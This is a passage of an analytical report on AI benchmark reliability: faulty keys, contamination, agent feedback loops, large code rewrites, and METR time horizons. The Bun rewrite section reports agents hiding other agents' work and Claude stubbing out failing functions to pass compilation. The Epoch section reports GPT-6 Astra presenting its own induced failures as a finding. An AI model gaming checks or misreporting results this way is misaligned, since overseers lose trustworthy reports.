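A faulty problem can have a correct answer key. OptiMind found wrong keys in only 25 of the 100 IndustryOR problems, which would cap scores at 75%. Most of the other faulty problems had ambiguous or incomplete descriptions, and a system can still happen to choose the intended reading. Researchers have also published several corrected versions of the benchmark, so scores listed under the same name may be based on different answer keys.

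A system can also match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the person or program that produced the key. This is more likely if the system was trained on problems with similar errors. When the OptiMind team recomputed the answers to 2,700 training problems associated with IndustryOR, 602 differed from the originals.

A more general formula allows for such matches. If a system solves a share a of the sound problems and matches the key on a share m of the faulty ones, then

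score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

For example, if half the problems are faulty, a system that solves 80% of the sound ones and matches 20% of the faulty keys scores 50%. Subtracting a from both sides gives

score − a = e × (m − a)

The benchmark therefore overstates a system's accuracy on sound problems only if the system matches faulty keys more often than it solves sound problems. Peran and colleagues treat published scores as optimistic upper limits because of the errors in the keys. That could be true of a system that learned the same errors in training, but wrong keys usually lower scores, and GPT-OSS-20B's large gains after cleaning suggest that they lowered its score.

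Correcting the keys also makes a matching best value better evidence that a formulation is right. The OptiMind experts checked 30 randomly chosen formulations from their own system that had matched the corrected keys, and all 30 were correct. With a sample this small, up to about 10% of the matching formulations could still be wrong.

### Leaked problems

Contamination raises scores because a language model can recall an answer it could not work out. Researchers look for it in several ways.

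To check for leaked problems, researchers compare a language model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends. A sudden drop on the newer problems suggests that the model recalled answers to the older ones, provided that the newer problems are no harder. Rahman and colleagues made this comparison for real Python classes and found almost no difference.

Researchers can check whether a language model has memorized a problem by changing the numbers or a condition so that the original answer is wrong. If they change a farmer's land in an NL4Opt problem from 500 acres to 400 and the model still gives the answer for 500, it is probably recalling the original. A lower score on altered problems is less conclusive, because the changes may have made them harder.

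In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, language models were given only the description of a bug and had to name the file that contained it. They were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, compared with at most 53% on projects that are not in SWE-bench. The 53% shows that models can often guess correctly, since a description may hint at the file's name. Contamination is a likely explanation for the difference, although some projects may also have more predictable file names.

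**Direct requests for the solution.** OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other language models about each problem in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three reproduced some original material. OpenAI gives these examples:

- GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact repair for a problem after seeing a short piece of its description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.
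- Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a description and its repair from the problem's identification number.

GPT-5 could see the reference repair and might have revealed it, so OpenAI used another language model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. The published results do not show how many of the 500 problems each language model could recall, or how many points recall added to its score.

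In one case, contamination helped GPT-5.2 pass overly strict tests. The tests for a Django problem require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added this setting around version 4.1, and it solved the problem. This was one of 31 problems GPT-5.2 solved that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

### Is SWE-bench Verified still usable?

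In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It argued mainly that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and many of the remaining problems were faulty.

Others have taken a milder view of the faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page explaining how the research group runs the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems contain errors. OpenAI's audit implies at least 16%, even though it covered only problems that o3 often failed. Yu and colleagues kept the problems and strengthened the tests, which catches more wrong repairs but does nothing about contamination.

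SWE-bench Verified can still separate a weak agent from a strong one, but it is a poor way to choose between leading agents that differ by a few points, as the reshuffled ranking shows. It also measures only roughly how often an agent's repairs are correct. With stronger tests, the top agent of late 2025 scored 62.2%. If it had also correctly solved all of the roughly 82 faulty problems without getting credit for any of them, its true success rate would have been about 79%. Its original score of 78.8% is at the top of the range between these two figures.

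SWE-bench Pro seems to be less contaminated. OpenAI found a few cases of contamination, but no language model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

### How much of the gap these faults explain

In optimization, correcting the answer keys would probably widen the score gap between the smallest and largest problems. Wrong keys mostly lower scores on NL4Opt, whereas the MIPLIB-NL keys come from known best values and are more reliable.

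Even if every valid-looking answer from GPT-5.1 that was marked wrong on MIPLIB-NL were correct, its score there would rise from 39% to 65%, still 17 points below its NL4Opt score.

Faulty problems matter much more for benchmarks of intermediate size. GPT-5.1 solved only 35.5% of the original OptMATH with solver code, while the slightly older GPT-5 solved 81.8% of OptiMind's corrected version. The two scores are not fully comparable because the corrected version leaves out a group of nonlinear problems. But such a large difference suggests that OptMATH's low scores are due more to missing data and other faults than to the size of its problems.

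In programming, weak tests raise scores on both small and large benchmarks, so correcting them would lower both. Overly strict tests could explain part of the gap. At the end of 2025, the best agents scored 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a gap of 33 points. If 16.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and 30% of those in SWE-bench Pro were impossible to pass, the agents would have scored 94% and 66% on the rest, a gap of 29 points. By this rough calculation, strict tests would account for only about four points of the difference.

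That calculation is only approximate, because agents can pass some of the broken problems. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the maximum would be 70% if no agent could pass any of the broken problems. Faults that were in the tests from the start cannot explain this rise. Better agents probably explain most of it, although contamination may have grown over the same period.

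## Tools, feedback and the test set-up

Many of the low scores so far come from single-shot tests, in which a language model gets no feedback on whether its program runs. Professionals run their programs, read the error messages and try again. Agents can do the same, so judging the gap fairly requires knowing how much of it disappears when they do.

### What the loop catches

An agent reads the files, writes a program, runs it, inspects the result and revises the program. It repeats the last three steps until a check passes or its time runs out.

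For the company with 50 products, 10 plants and 52 weeks, the agent's first program might misspell a solver function, apply one plant's capacity limit to all ten plants together, and add the opening stock every week instead of only in the first.

1. The first run crashes. The error message gives the line and the unknown name, and the agent corrects the spelling.
2. On the second run, the solver reports that no plan satisfies all the constraints. It can also list an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), a set of constraints that conflict but would stop conflicting if any one of them were dropped. The list includes the capacity limit, and the agent sees that it covers all ten plants and corrects it.
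3. On the third run, the solver returns an optimal plan. The opening stock is still wrong, but there is no error message.

For a product with 100 units in stock and a demand of 120 a week, this plan makes 1,040 units in the year. A check of meaning would compare supply with demand and find that 100 + 1,040 is far short of the 6,240 units that customers want. But if the agent writes that check with the same misunderstanding, it counts the opening stock 52 times, and the plan passes because 5,200 + 1,040 is exactly 6,240.

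| Source of feedback | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or interpreter | Invalid syntax, unknown names, many type errors | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Trial run | Crashes, missing files | Wrong results |
| Solver | Conflicting constraints, an objective with no limit | A consistent formulation of a different problem |
| Test suite | Wrong behaviour in the tested cases | Wrong behaviour in other cases |
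| Older program for the same job | Differences in output on the inputs compared | Untried inputs, errors that both programs share |

### What a check is worth

Suppose that each attempt is right with probability p, and that a check accepts every right answer but also a share w of the wrong ones. The agent keeps trying until the check accepts something. On any attempt, the chance of an accepted right answer is p and the chance of an accepted wrong one is (1 − p)w, so

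share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)w)

| Wrong answers that pass the check | Accepted answers that are right, p = 40% | Accepted answers that are right, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 57% | 18% |
| 10% | 87% | 53% |
| 1% | 99% | 92% |

A language model that is usually wrong can still produce reliable results if a strict check filters its output, but a weak check mainly removes the failures that a user would have noticed anyway.

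On MIPLIB-NL, GPT-5.1 was right on 39% of the problems and returned a wrong answer that looked valid on about 26%. If all the problems were equally hard, an agent that retried until its program gave a valid-looking result would get 60% of its answers right (39 / (39 + 26)). But the problems vary in difficulty, and GPT-5.1 solved only 42% of them at least once in eight attempts, so blind repetition would not have reached 60% even with a perfect check.

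Error messages should help more than retrying without feedback, but the one direct comparison on MIPLIB-NL is discouraging. The same calculation gives 41% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but the OptSkills agent, which could run and revise its programs, reached only 26.9%. Many of the programs that crashed probably also had a wrong formulation.

### Large data files with and without tools

Tools can also help before anything runs, by finding and sorting the data. *Large-Scale Optimization Model Auto-Formulation* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a system and a benchmark built for the purpose, called LEAN-LLM-OPT and Large-Scale-OR. The benchmark has 101 problems with data in separate files. "Large-scale" refers mainly to the amount of data. Problems average about 47,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 121 for NL4Opt, but only half have 100 or more variables.

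The system divides the work among three agents, all based on the same language model:

- One agent decides what type of problem it has, such as transportation or resource allocation, by looking up similar cases in a collection of 96 solved examples.
- Another picks the most relevant example and turns it into step-by-step instructions that show which data to fetch and how to arrange them.
- The last one follows the instructions, uses a search tool to pull the relevant rows from the files, and writes the formulation. A separate component translates it into solver code.

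For problems of mixed or unusual types, the agent gets more general instructions to look at the first few rows of each file, plan the variables and constraints, and extract the data with Python.

An answer counted as correct if it had the right optimal value:

| System | NL4Opt | Large-Scale-OR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 72.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with LEAN-LLM-OPT | 94.7% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 50.2% | 25.7% |
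| gpt-oss-20B with LEAN-LLM-OPT | 93.5% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.8% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.3% | 52.5% |

For GPT-4.1, the gap between small and large problems shrank from 58 points to 10. The language model and the problems stayed the same, so the set-up must have caused most of the original gap. None of the three agents is assigned to run and correct the program, so the gain came from handling the data in an organised way rather than from feedback.

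Much of the gain also depended on having a suitable example. When the researchers sent every problem through the general instructions, GPT-4.1's score fell to 54.5%. On the 25 revenue-management problems, it fell from 72% to 20%, the same as its score with no help. A template of the right type provided most of the solution here, whereas textbook templates misled language models on ZooKeeper. A company whose problem resembles nothing in the collection would probably get results closer to these lower scores.

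The researchers also compared each formulation with the correct one by hand. With the general instructions, only 45.5% of GPT-4.1's formulations were right, so about nine of its 101 answers had the right value but the wrong formulation. With the full system, there were only two such answers.

### The Singapore Airlines case

Liang and colleagues then tried the system on a problem from Singapore Airlines, which was to decide how many seats to offer at each fare on flights between Singapore, Hong Kong and Manila. The formulation has to allow for customers who buy a more expensive ticket when the cheap ones are gone, or switch to a competitor. The data came from a booking simulator trained on the airline's real sales. In 15 problems the flights were fixed, and in another 21 the program also had to choose which flights to operate. The problems were fairly small, with 25 to 61 variables in the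 second set.

The researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| System | Fares only | Fares and flights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 with instructions, no data tools | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 with data tools, no instructions | 20.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with both | 93.3% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with one worked example | 26.7% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with one worked example | 80.0% | 85.7% |

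With instructions only, GPT-4.1 wrote the right rules but could not get all the numbers out of the files. With data tools only, it got the numbers but often put them in the wrong places. Either weakness alone ruined nearly every answer, so adding just the instructions or just the tools looked almost useless.

On the fare problems, Gemini 3 Pro without the special tools got only two fewer answers right than the full system. Stronger language models may therefore need such tools less. Despite the 92% score, the airline would still need to check the full system's plans. For some problem sizes, they lost more than a tenth of the possible revenue on average, counting a failed program as zero revenue.

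### Repairing a formulation that has no solution

*OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) measured how well language models use a solver's feedback, which LEAN-LLM-OPT does not show. It used 976 supply-chain problems, 284 of which were kept for testing. Each describes a chain of two to five stages, from factory to shop, over 12 to 24 periods, and typically has 70 to 400 variables. A program inserted one error into each correct formulation, such as an inflated demand, a wrong delivery time or a wrong time index. Nine of the ten kinds of error left the problem with no feasible plan, and the tenth distorted the costs.

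The agent received a description of the intended formulation, the faulty code and the solver's IIS. It had up to 20 steps in which to query the solver or to relax, remove or change constraints. Once a feasible plan existed, a program applied up to five checks from inventory theory. One tested whether orders varied far more than customer demand. If a check failed, the agent received an explanation and had up to three rounds to respond.

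| System | Restored a feasible plan | Also passed the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-8B pair | 97.2% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.9% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.5% | 30.3% |
| Average of 22 untrained language models | 27.6% | 21.3% |

All 22 language models received exact feedback from the solver, but on average they found no feasible repair for 72% of the problems. Success depended on how directly the feedback pointed to the mistake. When the error was an impossible stock balance, the solver's list of conflicting constraints (the irreducible infeasible subsystem, or IIS) included the faulty one, and the leading models repaired 63% to 77% of the cases. When the error was inflated demand or a wrong time index, the conflict appeared elsewhere in the supply chain, and the same models repaired only 0% to 7%. Adding advice about supply chains to the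 prompt raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 7 points but lowered GPT-5.2's by 24.

The trained system uses two small language models, one to restore feasibility and one to pass the checks. Its results show that language models can learn to use solver feedback, at least for familiar errors. The training and test problems came from the same generator and contained the same ten kinds of error, so a company's own errors might be much harder for the system.

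A feasible repair can also make matters worse. If a factory's capacity limit conflicts with demand, removing the limit lets the solver find a plan, but the factory cannot carry it out. Ao and colleagues report that about one in four feasible repairs by the untrained language models failed the checks. Three of the 22 models failed mostly because of badly formatted answers, and for the other 19 the figure was closer to one in eight. These checks only test whether a plan looks reasonable, so a repair that raises a correct capacity limit could still pass.

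### Half a million lines in 11 days

Agents have had their largest successes so far in software. Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript applications, was written in Zig and had recurring crashes and memory leaks. Many came from errors that Rust's compiler would have rejected. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents based on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

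Sumner, who created Bun, spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others, which saw only the change, looked for reasons it was wrong.

None of the code worked when the first draft was complete, so it would have scored zero on a single-shot test. After the code was reorganised, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through as a list of tasks. The code was then run against Bun's existing tests, about 60,000 in total, which contain more than a million individual checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms.

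The loop needed supervision. Early on, some agents undid or hid other agents' work. When told to make the code compile, Claude began replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing useful. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions so that they would reject such workarounds. The formula for accepted answers does not account for the possibility that an agent revising its work until a check passes will find a way to pass without doing the task.

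The tests also missed regressions (faults that the old version did not have). Sumner had counted 19 by July 2026, all since fixed. In one, a Zig check also added a file to a list. The Rust equivalent is removed from the finished product along with everything inside it, so the feature worked for Bun's developers but failed for users. In another, the agents had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used up to 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects exceeded the new limit, but the tests were too small to reach it.

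The Rust version of Bun also fixed 128 bugs from the old one, and Claude Code has used it since June. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so most of the evidence comes from the company that sells Claude. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley, who created Zig, recalls that Sumner took on problems in the early days that he was not yet equipped to solve, with mediocre engineering results. This history is relevant to how much of Bun's improvement is due to Rust, but it has little bearing on whether agents can translate a large program.

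### GitHub's more gradual rewrite

GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agents from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14 weeks. Toub (2026), who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. He said it took about $120,000 in AI usage and three weeks of his time, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. These figures appear in a summary by Engineer's Codex (2026), *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*.

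Sumner replaced everything at once, whereas GitHub replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the migration, so each new component had to work with the rest of the product before GitHub replaced the next one. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) also mentions automated tests and human review.

Jovanović (2026) argues in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that GitHub's publicity, which credited "just one engineer and a team of agents", is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. Jovanović also points out that no human read all the Rust code. Confidence in the code therefore rests largely on the tests and on how it behaves in use.

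### Why rewrites suit agents

The agent can settle almost any question about what the new program should do by reading the old code, or by running it and comparing the results. Engineer's Codex makes this point and adds that agents tend to miss the old program's hidden behaviour, which fits several of Bun's regressions. New products are harder because nobody can fully specify in advance how they should work.

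Bun's tests were unusually useful because they were written in TypeScript and ran unchanged on both versions. Sumner had also built the original and could tell when the agents were going wrong. A smaller project had similar advantages. In February 2026, one engineer used agents to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular web framework, in about a week for $1,100 in AI usage. sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* reports that the project's own account listed four preconditions, including a well-specified target, and warned that the approach "doesn't work nearly as well" if any one is missing. The result covered 94% of the framework's functions, which may be enough for only some websites.

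These projects also had far more computing time than a benchmark allows. Bun's rewrite used about $165,000 of computing at list prices, whereas the agents in PolyCodeEval had ten minutes per file. And companies are more likely to publish a successful rewrite than an abandoned one, so the examples are weak evidence of how often such projects succeed.

### Tasks with and without a reliable check

The test set-up causes part of the gap between scores on small and large tasks. GPT-4.1's score on the same large problems rose from 15% to 85% when it had suitable tools and instructions, and the Specula agent got full marks on SysMoBench, where single-shot answers had done badly. A low single-shot score on a large task is therefore weak evidence that an agent will fail at it.

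The gap is more persistent where the only check is whether the program runs. Agents in *Opti-Agent-Bench* still scored poorly for correctness after several rounds of revision, and on RetailOpt-190, even with perturbation testing, ReLoop's repairs turned many visible failures into silent ones. These results fit the finding by Chen and colleagues that once a solver does the calculation, the main bottleneck is writing the constraints, which the solver cannot check for omissions.

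A reliable check does not guarantee success. The agents in TLAPS-Bench could consult a proof checker that accepts no wrong proofs, and the best agent still proved none of the 18 ZooKeeper properties. But the checker made its failures visible, so nobody would have relied on a false proof.

The same distinction applies within a single company. If an agent writes a replacement for an existing planning program, the company can run both programs on last year's data and investigate every difference, much as Bun's developers did with their tests. If the agent writes the company's first planning program, there is nothing to compare it with, so an expert has to check the rules one by one.

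## Estimating performance on large tasks

An expert who reviews an agent's formulations needs to know roughly how many will be wrong, and a company needs the same estimate before deciding whether to use the agent. Usually the only evidence is a benchmark score on other tasks. How well that score predicts the error rate depends on which tasks the benchmark contains as well as how many.

### Sampling error and coverage

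Part of any score is luck, because a benchmark contains only some of the problems that its authors could have written. If a language model solves a share p of n randomly chosen problems, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 95% on HumanEval's 164 problems has a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the same language model succeeds on only 45% of large tasks, that margin is too small to explain the 50-point gap.

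The formula applies only to problems like those in the benchmark. With 16,400 HumanEval problems, the margin would shrink to 0.3 points, but the score would be no better a measure of how well the language model can change a company's billing system. Measuring that requires different kinds of tasks.

Even for the same kind of problem, the formula can give too small a margin of error. RetailOpt-190 has 190 problems, but they come from only 38 templates, with five versions of each. If a language model always got all five versions right or all five wrong, the benchmark would give only as much information as 38 separate problems, and the true margin would be 2.2 times as large.

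### Reweighting by task size

When a benchmark contains some large tasks but too few, a company can correct for the difference by weighting the results to match its own work. Suppose a language model has these results:

| Task size | Accuracy | Share of the test | Share of the company's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 95% | 80% | 20% |
| Medium | 60% | 15% | 30% |
| Large | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| **Overall** | | **86%** | **47%** |

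The test score is 0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 20 = 86%. With the company's weights, the same accuracies give 0.20 × 95 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.50 × 20 = 47%.

The forecast is much less certain than the test score. If only ten of the test's 200 tasks are large and the language model solved two of those ten, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on large tasks runs from about 6% to 51%. Across that interval, the overall test score varies only from 85% to 88%, but the company's forecast varies from 40% to 62%. A test with 100 large tasks would narrow the interval considerably, so a benchmark meant for forecasting should have most of its tasks at the sizes where most of the work is.

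The company also has to decide whether to count tasks or hours. If a small task takes an employee one hour, a medium one five hours and a large one 40, the 47% of tasks that the language model completes account for only 23% of the hours.

Reweighting works only if the groups capture what makes tasks difficult. Grouping by size alone would have failed badly for MIPLIB-NL, where average accuracy even on the group of smallest problems was 47 points lower than on NL4Opt. Grouping by data format or by how unusual the rules are might have worked better.

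### Extending a curve beyond the data

If a benchmark has no tasks as large as the company's, the usual approach is to plot accuracy against size and extend the curve. The result then depends mostly on which curve the forecaster chooses. Suppose a language model solves 90% of tasks with 10 steps and 81% of tasks with 20 steps. Each of the three curves below fits both measurements exactly:

| Steps | Constant error rate | Logistic curve | Same loss per doubling |
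|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (measured) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 (measured) | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 80 (forecast) | 43% | 49% | 63% |
| 320 (forecast) | 3% | 18% | 45% |

The first column uses the formula pⁿ. In the second, each doubling of the length divides the odds of success by the same factor. In the third, each doubling lowers the probability of success by nine percentage points. The forecasts differ by 20 points at 80 steps, and at 320 steps they range from near-certain failure to almost even odds. A few measurements at 80 steps would help to choose between them, while more between 10 and 20 steps would hardly help.

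A performance curve also applies only to the set-up it was measured on. On OPT-Engine, a forecast based on the steep curve for text reasoning would have been far too low for performance with solver code.

### METR's time horizon

The numbers of steps and variables are hard to compare across different kinds of work. METR instead measures the size of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A language model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

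*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 228 software tasks that METR used until May 2026. Professionals typically made about four timed attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of very long ones. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no reliable times, so it used an expert's estimate. Language models then attempted each task several times as agents, and a program scored the results.

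METR fits a logistic curve to the results of each language model:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1, so p is one-half. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a language model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1. Its 80% horizon is 12 × 1/4 = 3 hours, and its 99% horizon is 12 × 1/99 hours, or about seven minutes. A company that needs near-certain success can therefore delegate only tasks much shorter than 12 hours.

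Even the seven-minute figure is not a real measurement. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths. Nearly all of them would have to be free of faults. If 2% were broken, a perfect system would score 98% and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 50% horizon, at 59 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes later that year, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. By May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It then added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public language models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are now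 doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance of success on any one task may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

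### How far to trust the horizons

The most common objection to the horizons is that they are estimated from few tasks. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the blogger shash42 pointed out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that decided most comparisons between leading language models in 2025. With 14 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is 26 percentage points.

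METR agrees that the horizons are imprecise. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 5 to 66 hours. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) names the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. Excluding the tasks with public text, about 15% of the total, reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well.

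The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR changed the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that every task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it fits occasional failures on very easy tasks by sloping more gently, and a gentler slope reaches 50% later. Without those failures, the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

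The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and taking failed human attempts into account would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged. This supports METR's main claim about progress but is less useful to a company, which needs to know the horizons themselves.

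Another problem is that equal ratios of task length may not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's formula with a more flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better on all 12 of their measures. Difficulty for AI systems hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the pattern measured so far to continue for longer tasks. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, so claims about how much better a system has become are hard to justify.

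If the trend continued for another year at tenfold growth, the time horizon would rise from 27 hours to 270, or about seven working weeks. METR notes that most projects of that length require people to work together, while its tasks were all self-contained, so it is unclear what a forecast horizon of several weeks would mean.

Forecasts based on the trend have also been too low. In January 2026, Cotra used the trend to predict a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 27 hours that METR reported in November is only slightly above her prediction, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

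The most important objection for industrial tasks is about which tasks the method covers. METR's original tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* lists unrealistic tasks as its first criticism. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running tests. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. On some collections of tasks, the method hardly works. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study of a broad range of paid work in which the time people needed poorly predicted whether AI systems would succeed.

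METR's November update includes more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Language models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on such tasks, but a time horizon measured on checkable software work does not show how quickly.

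### Tests on real work

Testing agents on work that people have been paid to do avoids much of this extrapolation. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

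The margin of error at 41.3% is about 6 points, so luck does not explain the rise or the difference between the language models. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 solved nearly all of HumanEval, while no agent could complete more than six of these projects. But HumanEval and the index test different kinds of work, and many of the projects have little to do with programming. The contrast is a reason to be wary of the level reading, but it does not measure the effect of size.

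Epoch AI tests agents on its own work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Its staff grade the results by hand against requirements they would expect an employee to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the language models it was testing.

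The 65% does not measure how much of Epoch's work AI can do. The requirements that the agents met may have been the easier ones, and an employee still has to find and fix the mistakes in the rest. But a test that drops tasks once agents can do them will also understate what agents contribute. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

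*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six language models met Epoch's employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Two Claude models matched a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the agents tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves language models to users. An average over all research tasks would therefore mislead a team that does mainly one or the other.

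On METR's checkable tasks, the best public language models reached about the same success rate on 27-hour tasks, which are roughly ten times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds an even larger difference at 80% success. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from other benchmark scores and compared them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same language models, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's.

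Part of the difference may come from whose time is measured. METR's times are for people new to the task. If OpenAI's times are for its own researchers, who know the code and the goals, a newcomer might need far longer than two to four hours for the same work.

Some real tasks are also impossible, as Naam discusses in a reply to critics. If 15% of the tasks in a collection cannot be done as described, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The 80% horizon could then be very short even for an agent that handles long, well-described tasks, just as a few broken tasks would make METR's 99% horizon zero. Naam's ratios are therefore a better guide to how often delegation fails at these companies than to how capable the agents are.

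OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to give the agents. If they keep the hardest work for themselves, the agents' success rate is higher than it would be across all the staff's tasks. If they hand over harder work as the agents improve, the success rate rises more slowly than the agents' ability.

### Do benchmarks at least get the ranking right?

High scores on small problems clearly do not predict how well a model will do on real work, and the evidence is mixed on whether they predict how models will rank. In the first tests on MIPLIB-NL, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked in the same order on NL4Opt and on the larger problems. But their NL4Opt scores were only about four points apart, which is within the margin of error, so the matching order may be partly due to chance.

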